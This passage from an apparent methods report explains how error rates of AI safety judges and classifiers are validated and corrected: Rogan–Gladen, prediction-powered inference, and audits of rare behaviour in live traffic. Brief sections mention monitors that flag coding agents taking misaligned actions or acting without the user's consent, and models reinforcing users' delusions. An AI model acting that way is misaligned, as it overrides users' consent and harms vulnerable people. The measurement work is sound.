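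A second test also suggests that the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy on responses that the other three had all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, this accuracy would be about the same as usual, but it fell to as low as 17%. Wrong human labels would produce the same pattern, since every judge that gave the right answer would be marked wrong, but they probably don't explain most of it. At the 5% disagreement rate from the team's review, about 330 of the 6,642 labels would be wrong, while the researchers collected 971 responses that at most one judge had labelled correctly.

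The paper also offers a set of 41 easier-to-judge requests, on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. The researchers chose these requests based on accuracy on the same labels, so the figure would probably be lower for new responses. Anyone who uses only these requests would also learn less about harms that are hard to recognise.

### Results between the two

Several other validations fall between these two. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini on responses that models with and without safety training gave to harmful requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked a Claude judge on responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. *DailySafe* (2026) covers everyday conversations that include images, and *MHSafeEval* (2026) covers mental-health counselling. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had judges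 and people rate the severity of models' reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5, and *MUSE* (2026) sorted responses into five levels, from compliance to refusal.

| Validation | Items compared | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200, half of them flagged | 93% | 0.86 (from the published counts) |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185, with extra unsafe ones | – | 0.86 |
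| *DailySafe* | 300 at random | 89.7% | – |
| *Chain of Risk*, final answers | 80, balanced | 86.7% (exact score) | 0.74 (safe or unsafe) |
| *MHSafeEval* | 86 to 91 | 77.9% to 86.8% | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *MUSE* | 140, chosen by the judge's label | 66.4% (five levels) | 0.55 |

The judges can't be ranked from this table because they were tested on items with little in common. *DailySafe* has the lower agreement rate even though it used Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. *DailySafe* also reports agreement after its researchers reviewed the disagreements, which tends to raise the figure.

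The low kappas in *MHSafeEval* are probably due largely to class imbalance. An 86.8% agreement rate with a kappa in that range means that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, which happens when most items belong to one class. The researchers also excluded items that an annotator had marked as neutral. These were probably among the harder items, so agreement on the full set may well have been lower.

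In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, people judged 99 of 100 responses flagged by GPT-4o-mini to be unsafe, compared with about 22% of those flagged by StrongREJECT in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The better judge may explain part of the difference, but so do the responses being judged. They came from models without safety training, which comply with many harmful requests, so there were many true positives to find. The responses also hadn't been selected from thousands of attempts.

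GPT-4o-mini's misses outnumbered its false alarms by 13 to 1, the reverse of the pattern Lin and colleagues found in their judge. People called 13 of the 100 unflagged responses unsafe. If the same 13% applied to a model with only 10% of its responses flagged, the weighting formula would put the judge's sensitivity at 46%, meaning it would miss more than half of the unsafe responses. The 13% may not apply to such a model, since many of the misses could have come from the models without safety training, but the rate would be worth checking before using this judge to certify a well-behaved model.

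Agreement between people suggests how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Chain of Risk*, judges and people gave exactly the same score to 84.7% of the reasoning passages, while pairs of people did so for 80.9%. In *MUSE*, the result depended on where the researchers drew the line between compliance and refusal. Kappa was 0.61 between judge and human and 0.56 between two humans with one boundary, but 0.57 and 0.69 with another. The human comparison used only 50 items, too few to give either difference much weight. If people disagree because the task is unclear, matching their rate of agreement is also a lower standard than it sounds.

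*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared judges with one another on six safety criteria and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence. A validation set of mostly violent content could therefore overstate a judge's reliability on financial advice.

### What developers publish

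System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes include error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of biological safeguards by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. SecureBio decided in advance which requests the system should refuse and which were benign.

| System with safeguards | Refused, of those it should refuse | Allowed, of benign requests | Youden's J |
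|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% | 0.78 |

The first two columns correspond to sensitivity and specificity. GPT-6 Astra's safeguards caught more of the harmful requests, but they rejected nearly five times as many benign ones. These figures describe the model and its classifiers together, so they don't measure how well any one classifier performed. They also count "soft" refusals, in which the response doesn't really answer the request. A panel of models judged which responses were soft refusals, so the figures include any errors the panel made.

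To test classifiers that detect misuse, OpenAI built its own set of examples from borderline production cases, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic data, and experts checked them. As in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, error rates from such a set describe difficult cases and may be far from the rates on everyday traffic.

The card also shows how precision depends on how often the target behaviour occurs. OpenAI's misalignment monitor grades the behaviour of its coding agents by severity. The highest grade is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor has only ever assigned it in error or in response to a synthetic test, so the grade's precision on real traffic has been zero. Even an excellent monitor would have zero precision if no agent had ever taken such an action.

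The card also shows how an apparent miss can come from the reference. In one set of tests, a monitor had to determine whether an agent had taken actions that required the user's consent, and an automated grader supplied the reference answers. OpenAI's staff read the monitor's misses and found that most were mismatches between the monitor and the grader, for instance over which file operation needed confirmation.

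Other published scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the second stage of its misuse monitoring as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and applies it. In OpenAI's technical report on the model, the larger version has an F1 score of 82.9% on a 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on another dataset, ToxicChat. F1 combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*). An F1 of 82.9% could mean a precision of 75% and a sensitivity of 93%, or the reverse, and a team deciding whether to block messages automatically would need to know which.

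### What European law requires

Since 17 February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online intermediaries to report on their content moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. The requirement applies to how platforms moderate their users' content, so it does not cover the judges that AI developers use in their own safety tests.

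Early reports were hard to compare because platforms followed different practices, as the European Commission acknowledges in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Common templates have applied since 1 July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the first reporting period for these templates as July to December 2025 for very large platforms and search engines, and all of 2026 for all other providers.

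A common template makes the figures easier to find, but two platforms can enter very different measurements in the same field. One might count only the removals it reversed on appeal, which captures some of its false alarms and none of its misses. Another might label a random sample of all posts and report overall accuracy, which can be high even if the system misses every violation. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that never removes anything is 99% accurate.

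## How can a rate measured by an imperfect classifier be corrected?

An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can use the share of responses it flags to estimate the share that are truly unsafe. The method comes from medicine, where screening tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and derived the adjustment now named after them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language-model judges. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the same data but makes different assumptions, and the two can give quite different estimates.

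### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

If *x* is the true share of unsafe responses in a batch and 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate, the expected flag rate *f* is, as before,

*f* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

Collecting the terms in *x* gives

*f* = *J* × *x* + (1 − specificity),

where *J* is Youden's J. This is a straight line, and solving it for *x* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

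*x* = (*f* − (1 − specificity)) / *J*.

Lin and colleagues' judge had a sensitivity of 98.4%, a specificity of 86.3% and a J of 0.847 on their 500 labelled responses. If it flags 3,000 of 10,000 new responses, the estimated unsafe rate is (0.300 − 0.137) / 0.847 = 0.192, or 19.2%. As a check, that rate implies about 1,924 unsafe responses, of which the judge would flag about 1,893. It would also flag about 1,106 of the 8,076 safe ones, for a total of about 3,000.

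The raw rate is too high here because false alarms outnumber misses. The two balance when the true rate equals

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)).

The raw rate is too high on average below that point and too low above it. For this judge, that point is 89%. Other judges err in the opposite direction. GPT-4o-mini's errors in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* were mostly misses, and the published counts put its balance point at about 9%. Correcting a 30% flag rate with those counts, taken at face value, would raise it to 33%.

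### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

The estimate depends on three measured numbers, each with its own random error. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1/*J* points, here 1.18. An error of one point in specificity moves it by (1 − *x*)/*J*, or 0.95, and an error of one point in sensitivity moves it by *x*/*J*, or 0.23. Squaring these effects and multiplying each by the variance of the number concerned gives

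variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *x*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀ + *x*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁] / *J*²,

where *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, *N* is the number of new responses, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the reference set.

In the example, the standard error is 1.9 points and the 95% interval runs from 15.5% to 23.1%. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples and here gives 15.1% to 22.8%. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the raw rate was nearly right.

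Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the reference set. The 314 safe reference responses contribute 91% of the variance, the 186 unsafe ones 1%, and the 10,000 new responses 8%. Running the judge on a million new responses would narrow the margin only from ±3.8 points to ±3.6. An analyst who treated the error rates as exact would get an interval from 18.2% to 20.3%, less than a third as wide as it should be. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticised this practice in COVID-19 surveys because researchers never know a test's error rates with certainty.

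A corrected rate can depend heavily on a few reference items, as a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The study that validated the test had included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1.0% if two had.

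Since the terms in the variance formula are so unequal, the mix of labels matters as well as the number. Lee and colleagues show that when both error rates are low, the shortest interval comes from a ratio of roughly

*n*₀/*n*₁ = ((1 − *f*)/*f*) × √((1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)).

For the running example this ratio is 6.8, or 436 safe responses and 64 unsafe ones out of 500. That split would reduce the margin from ±3.8 points to ±3.3, about as much as adding 165 labels in the original mix. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of perhaps ten items of each kind, because the formula needs rough error rates. The split is hard to achieve in practice because an item's true label is unknown until a person labels it, and choosing items by the classifier's verdict distorts the error rates unless the analyst reweights them. In this case a random sample of 500 new responses would do nearly as well,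 since it would contain about 404 safe responses and 96 unsafe ones.

No allocation of labels can make up for a poor judge, because the variance formula divides by *J*². With the numerator unchanged, the standard error is five times as large at a *J* of 0.2 as at a *J* of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a *J* of only 0.09 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers to biology questions, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Since that interval includes zero, the correction could involve dividing by zero. A classifier with a *J* of zero flags safe and unsafe responses equally often, so its flag rate contains no information about the true rate.

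These intervals cover only random error, not error from the extra flagged responses that Lin and colleagues may have included in their sample. With the reweighted error rates (a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 94%), a flag rate of 30% corrects to 27%, well above the interval of 15% to 23%.

### What a negative estimate signals

If the same judge flags only 10% of the new responses, the formula gives (0.100 − 0.137) / 0.847 = −0.044, or −4.4%. At these error rates, the expected flag rate must lie between the false-alarm rate (13.7%) and the sensitivity (98.4%), whatever the true rate is. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below 0 or above 1 means the observed rate is incompatible with the error rates used to correct it.

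Chance could explain a negative corrected rate when the judge flags 10% of a new batch. The false-alarm rate was estimated from only 314 safe responses, and its 95% interval is 10.3% to 17.9%. A true false-alarm rate just under 10% is unlikely but possible, and it would mean that the new batch contains almost nothing unsafe. The other explanation is that the judge makes fewer false alarms on the new responses than it did on the reference set. With the reweighted error rates, the same 10% flag rate corrects to a true rate of about 5%. Chance is not a plausible explanation in more extreme cases, such as Kimi-Audio, where the judge flagged none of the 520 responses and the corrected rate is −16%.

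Lee and colleagues' published code replaces negative estimates with zero. Zero is more sensible than −4.4% as a final figure, but the replacement hides the warning, so the unclipped number is worth checking first. Clipping also makes the average of several estimates too high, most often when the behaviour is very rare. If the true rate is zero and the error rates are right, about half the estimates will be negative by chance and should cancel the positive ones, but they can't once they are set to zero.

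### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them to measure the judge's bias directly, and subtracts it:

1. Take the judge's flag rate on the new responses, here 30%.
2. Take the judge's bias on the reference set, which was 8.0 points (its flag rate of 45.2% minus the human rate of 37.2%).
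3. Subtract the bias from the new flag rate, which gives 22.0%.

The original method had a weakness. When the judge is poor, subtracting its bias adds more noise than its verdicts remove, and the result can be less precise than the human labels would have been alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

*x* = human rate on the reference set + λ × (new flag rate − reference flag rate).

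With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ calculates the λ that gives the smallest variance. For yes-or-no labels, the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, works out as

λ = (*p* − *m*) × *N*/(*N* + *n*),

where *p* is the judge's precision, *m* is the share of unflagged items that people label unsafe, and *n* is the size of the reference set. A judge whose flagged items are no more likely to be unsafe than its unflagged ones gets a weight of zero. In the running example *p* is 81.0% and *m* is 1.1%, so λ is 0.76 and the estimate is 37.2 + 0.76 × (30.0 − 45.2) = 25.6%.

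With yes-or-no labels, PPI++ amounts to counting 81.0% (*p*) of the flagged responses as unsafe, as in the reference set, and 1.1% (*m*) of the unflagged ones. If *f* is the flag rate over all 10,500 responses, including the reference set, then *f p* + (1 − *f*) *m* also comes to 25.6%.

### Why the methods disagree

The same judge and labels have now produced estimates of 19.3%, 22.0% and 25.6%. The estimates differ because the reference set does not look like a random sample of the new batch. The judge flagged 45.2% of the reference responses, compared with 30% of the new ones, a gap nearly seven times its standard error.

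If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, the Rogan–Gladen figure is correct. At the new, lower true rate, the judge's bias is then 10.7 points, while PPI subtracts only 8.0, and the judge's precision is about 63%, lower than the 81% that PPI++ relies on.

The ordering changes if people instead label 500 responses drawn at random from the population being measured. The last column of the table gives the margins for that case, assuming a true rate of 19.3%, 10,000 further responses and the same error rates as before.

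| Method | Estimate from Lin and colleagues' reference set | 95% margin with 500 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 37.2% | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 19.3% | ±3.4 points |
| PPI | 22.0% | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | 25.6% | ±2.4 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that this ranking of the three corrections holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can reach from such data. In their simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

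They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 35 to 44 for PPI. For Rogan–Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless for a number that has to lie between 0 and 100%.

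Lee and colleagues argue the opposite. Reference sets are expensive, so teams often collect one in advance and reuse it on new batches of data with different true rates. In their simulation, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and half of the new items were positive. The formulas give an average PPI estimate of 40% when a quarter of the reference items are positive, and 60% when three quarters are. Rogan–Gladen gives 50%, the true rate, in both cases. But the simulation kept the judge's error rates constant, which favours Rogan–Gladen. If the new responses are also harder to judge, or come from a model with a misleading style, Rogan–Gladen can be wrong as well.

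A fresh random sample of labelled items avoids this problem because it reflects both the new true rate and the judge's errors on the new items. PPI++ is the better choice when such a sample is available. When the only labels come from an older or deliberately balanced set, Rogan–Gladen is more defensible, though its interval doesn't account for changes in the error rates.

Both approaches extend to scores with more than two levels. PPI can subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores. Rogan–Gladen needs a table of how often the judge gives each score for each true score, which requires many more labels. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of six-level paper reviews, the judge put 312 of 1,000 papers in "weak accept" when only 250 belonged there, and the correction reduced the count to about 265.

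### Putting limits on the error rates

All of these estimates are noisy when there are few labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias to reduce this noise. They build on maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that makes the observed counts most probable. Those counts include both the labelled table and the flags on the new items. In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly as precise as PPI++ for yes-or-no labels, but with few labels it can give implausible error rates.

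Shen and colleagues therefore use the labelled items to restrict the sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges that each have a 75% probability of containing the true value. For a table like Lin and colleagues', the range would be about 12% to 16% for the false-alarm rate and about 97% to 99% for the sensitivity. Fewer labels would give wider ranges. The method also uses the share of positives in the reference set as evidence about the true rate, so it needs a random sample, as PPI does.

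They measured success by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, which counts bias and random error together. On SafeRLHF, a dataset for estimating how often a model gives unsafe answers, the limits reduced this error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the existing methods would need about 10% more labels to match this. Splitting the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately gave a larger gain, of more than 30% when labels were scarce.

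These gains depend on the limits being roughly right, and a range with a 75% probability misses the true value a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues' theory covers only the simpler case in which the analyst fixes both error rates in advance. In that case, when failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate biases the result far more than an equal error in sensitivity. The bias is 49 times as large if 2% of responses are unsafe. More labels reduce the random error but not this bias, so fixed limits become harmful in a large study.

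### Why not use the human labels alone?

A team with 500 human labels could simply report the share that people called unsafe, provided that the 500 responses are a random sample of the population of interest. In the table above, Rogan–Gladen only reduces the margin from ±3.5 points to ±3.4, even though the judge is fairly good and has scored 10,000 more responses.

Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction has the smaller variance, given the same number of human labels, a large reference set and an unlimited supply of judged responses. With sensitivity and specificity both equal to *q*, conditions are most favourable at a true rate of 50%. There the correction wins if

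1/4 ≥ *q*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)²,

which simplifies to (2*q* − 1)² ≥ 1/2. So *q* has to be at least 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or 85.4%. At other true rates the judge has to be better still.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

For Lin and colleagues' judge, which has unequal error rates, the range is 17% to 97%, so a true rate of 19.3% falls just inside it.

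Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between answers, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition, which suggests that the task matters as much as the judge. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so no judge can match every vote. A judge that looks for explicit violations of a written policy might qualify more easily.

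A judge that fails this test can still be useful. Rogan–Gladen can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. In a random sample, the share of unsafe labels is also a direct estimate of the unsafe rate, and PPI++ uses both kinds of information. In the running example, PPI++ gives a margin of ±2.4 points with 500 human labels. Matching that margin without the judge would take about 1,010.

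*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result from *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. If a model responds safely 98% of the time, the judge would have to be right more than 98% of the time to reduce the number of labels by more than half.

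Even PPI++ may not help when there are few labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as essentially never worse than using human labels alone, but their proofs concern large samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ uses the same labels twice, once to estimate the rate and once to decide how much weight to give the judge. In a small sample, the second use adds error. Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena results are consistent with this. With only 41 to 49 labels per comparison, their 90% PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, whereas the textbook formula gives intervals of 24 to 26 points from the human labels alone.

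Using a classifier makes more sense when a team has many rates to measure, because the team can reuse one reference set for the Rogan–Gladen correction as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. With human labels alone, it would need to label a new sample for every model and every month.

Reporting the raw flag rate is sometimes better than correcting it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2003 finding by Greiner that a corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one, because the correction removes bias but adds noise. In Lee and colleagues' ranking test, correction helped in some cases and hurt in others. They ranked six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena, over 100 random divisions of the data, and counted how often the whole ranking was correct.

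| Judge | Share of comparisons with human labels | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw rates already put the models in nearly the right order, and correcting them with error rates estimated from a small sample disrupted that order. With four times as many labels, the correction helped. Using a single pair of error rates for all six models would have preserved the order, because when J is positive the formula applies the same shift and stretch to every rate.

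## How can very rare behaviour in live traffic be measured?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 7 in every 10,000 people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At rates this low, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand produces more false flags than correct ones. Correcting its counts also takes far more human labels than any reference set described so far contains.

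### OpenAI's estimates

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three kinds of conversation.

| What the user or message shows | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Indicators of suicidal planning, intent or ideation | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

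The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a total. In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts. The percentages are small, but OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so 0.07% is about 630,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.35 million.

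The definitions come from OpenAI's "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad responses to them. The mental-health taxonomy also includes milder signals, such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies. The emotional-reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. A slightly wider definition could change any of these rates considerably.

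More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the model's responses, or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. They were judging whether a response was desirable, not whether the user showed signs of psychosis, so this range doesn't measure how consistently experts would apply the definitions behind the prevalence figures.

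OpenAI did not publish its detection system's sensitivity or specificity, or confidence intervals for the rates. It also did not say whether the rates are based on raw flags, corrected estimates or human-checked counts. If 0.07% is a raw flag rate, the estimate of the true rate depends heavily on the unpublished sensitivity and specificity, as the Rogan–Gladen formula shows.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed sensitivity | True rate if 0.07% are flagged |
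|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 90% | 0.011% |
| 0.03% | 90% | 0.044% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.067% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.120% |

Counting users is harder still, because each message is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each person sends 50 messages a week and is counted after one flag. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 0.01% per message, about 0.5% of users would be wrongly counted, seven times the published figure. Real errors probably cluster (a novelist may trigger many in one week), and OpenAI may require more than one flag. Either would reduce the number of users wrongly counted.

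The company called the figures initial estimates that might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools evolve. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers undesired responses in early live tests, noting "wide error bars", but gives no rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives results from difficult internal tests. Neither these nor the February 2026 update revises the estimated share of users in distress.

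### Precision at 7 in 10,000

Suppose the true rate is 0.07% and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, much better than the judges in earlier examples. Among 10,000 users, it would flag on average 6.3 of the 7 positives and 10 of the 9,993 negatives. Precision is then 6.3 / 16.3, or about 39%, and the raw rate is 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

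Missed cases distort the raw rate much less. Dobi and colleagues show that, for rare violations, the relative error is approximately

false-alarm rate / true rate − (1 − sensitivity).

Here the first term is 0.1 / 0.07, or 143%, and the second is 10%. The second term cannot exceed 100%, but the first grows without limit as the behaviour becomes rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

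False alarms also make trends harder to detect. If the true rate halved to 0.035%, this classifier's flag rate would fall by only 19%. If specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, perhaps after a model update, the flag rate would rise by 61% even if users' behaviour stayed the same. For this reason, Pinterest checks sudden increases before accepting them as real. When an alert fires, the team relabels the same sampled items and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to policy specialists.

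### Why correction needs so many labels

Recovering the true 0.07% from the flag rate requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 conversations that people have labelled harmless, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.054% to 0.184%. Putting those limits into the correction gives estimates of the true rate from 0.12% down to −0.02%, which is too wide a range to establish that the behaviour occurs.

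To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the number of labelled negatives must be about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.999 × 0.001 / 0.0001² ≈ 384,000.

Even then, the uncertainty in specificity alone moves the corrected rate by 0.011 points either way, or 16% of the true value.

In a random sample of 384,000 conversations, most labels would only confirm that ordinary conversations don't contain the behaviour. The classifier would flag only about 630 of the conversations, and people could find nearly all the false alarms by reading those. An audit can therefore measure precision directly on flagged conversations from the traffic of interest, without needing to know specificity.

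### Auditing a million conversations

If the same classifier screens a million conversations, 700 of them positive, it flags 1,629. Of those, 630 are positive, and the other 70 positives are among the 998,371 conversations it doesn't flag. The auditors don't know how many positives are in either group. To estimate this, they draw a stratified sample and multiply the share of positives in each group's sample by the group's size.

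| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,629 | 500 | 193 | 629 |
| Unflagged | 998,371 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for the flagged group has a margin of about ±58, which the auditors could eliminate by labelling all 1,629 flagged conversations. The unflagged group is harder to measure because it has only 70 misses among nearly a million conversations, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 50% chance of containing none.

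A random sample of unflagged conversations can contain no positives even if the whole group has some. If a share *m* of the group is positive, the chance that *n* random conversations include no positives is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 labels with no positives, the 95% upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed conversations in the whole unflagged group. The total number of positives could then be from about 629 to 929, and the classifier's sensitivity could be as low as 68%, before allowing for the margin on the flagged group. Reducing the limit to 30 missed conversations would take 100,000 labels with no positives.

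If the sample contains a positive, that one label adds about 100 conversations to the estimate. It makes sense to have a second person check it, since a mistaken label would add just as many.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can use a classifier's scores to decide where to look for misses. Suppose 60 of the 70 missed positives are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, just below the threshold. The auditors could spend 2,000 of their 10,000 labels on this band and 8,000 on everything below it. They would expect to find about 12 positives in the band, each representing only five conversations. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would fall from 84 to 38.

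*Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) uses a version of this design for Reddit comments, with ten groups based on a classifier's scores. The standard rule for minimising the variance gives each group a number of labels proportional to

*N* × √(*P*(1 − *P*)),

where *N* is the group's size and *P* is its share of positives. In the example above, this rule gives the band near the threshold 20% of the labels, although it contains only 1% of the unflagged conversations. Since *P* is unknown beforehand, auditors need a pilot sample or a guess.

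*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but not biased, because people still make the final decision on each sampled item. That holds only if the auditors also sample the low-scoring conversations, where the classifier's misses would be. Concentrating labels near the threshold weakens the guarantee for those conversations. If the 8,000 labels below the band turned up no positives, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 370 misses, compared with 300 under the simpler design.

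Dobi and colleagues vary the sampling rate continuously instead of using bands. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and the estimate weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating content, so posts with more views count for more. In production, adding the risk score increased the share of positives in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

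Sampling high-scoring items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling by the score's fourth power raised the share of positives in the sample to 20%, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The few low-scoring items in the sample had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

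### Why developers also use difficult test sets

A random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to compare two models' responses. Developers therefore collect or invent difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after an update, a language-model grader passed 92.6% of responses on mental health, up from 27.3%, and 97.6% on emotional reliance, up from 50.7%. Such tests can also cover dangerous situations that might not appear in a traffic sample of any practical size.

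The 27.3% and 92.6% scores come from test sets that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were handling badly, and OpenAI warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This selection can also exaggerate an improvement. For example, two models might each fail on 5% of conversations, but on unrelated ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% if it repeated them and the second would score about 95%, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI separately estimated that undesired responses to challenging mental-health conversations fell by 65% in live traffic. This is evidence that its update helped, but the test scores alone can't show how much.

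Test rates can be far higher than traffic rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 17.8% of responses to challenging harassment prompts violated policy, while the estimated rate for ordinary traffic was 0.056% of conversation turns, about 320 times lower. The nonprofit Transluce found that recent models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, but many of its 157 simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. Multiplying these percentages by the 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would not give a rate of harm, because the simulated users aren't a random sample of those people.

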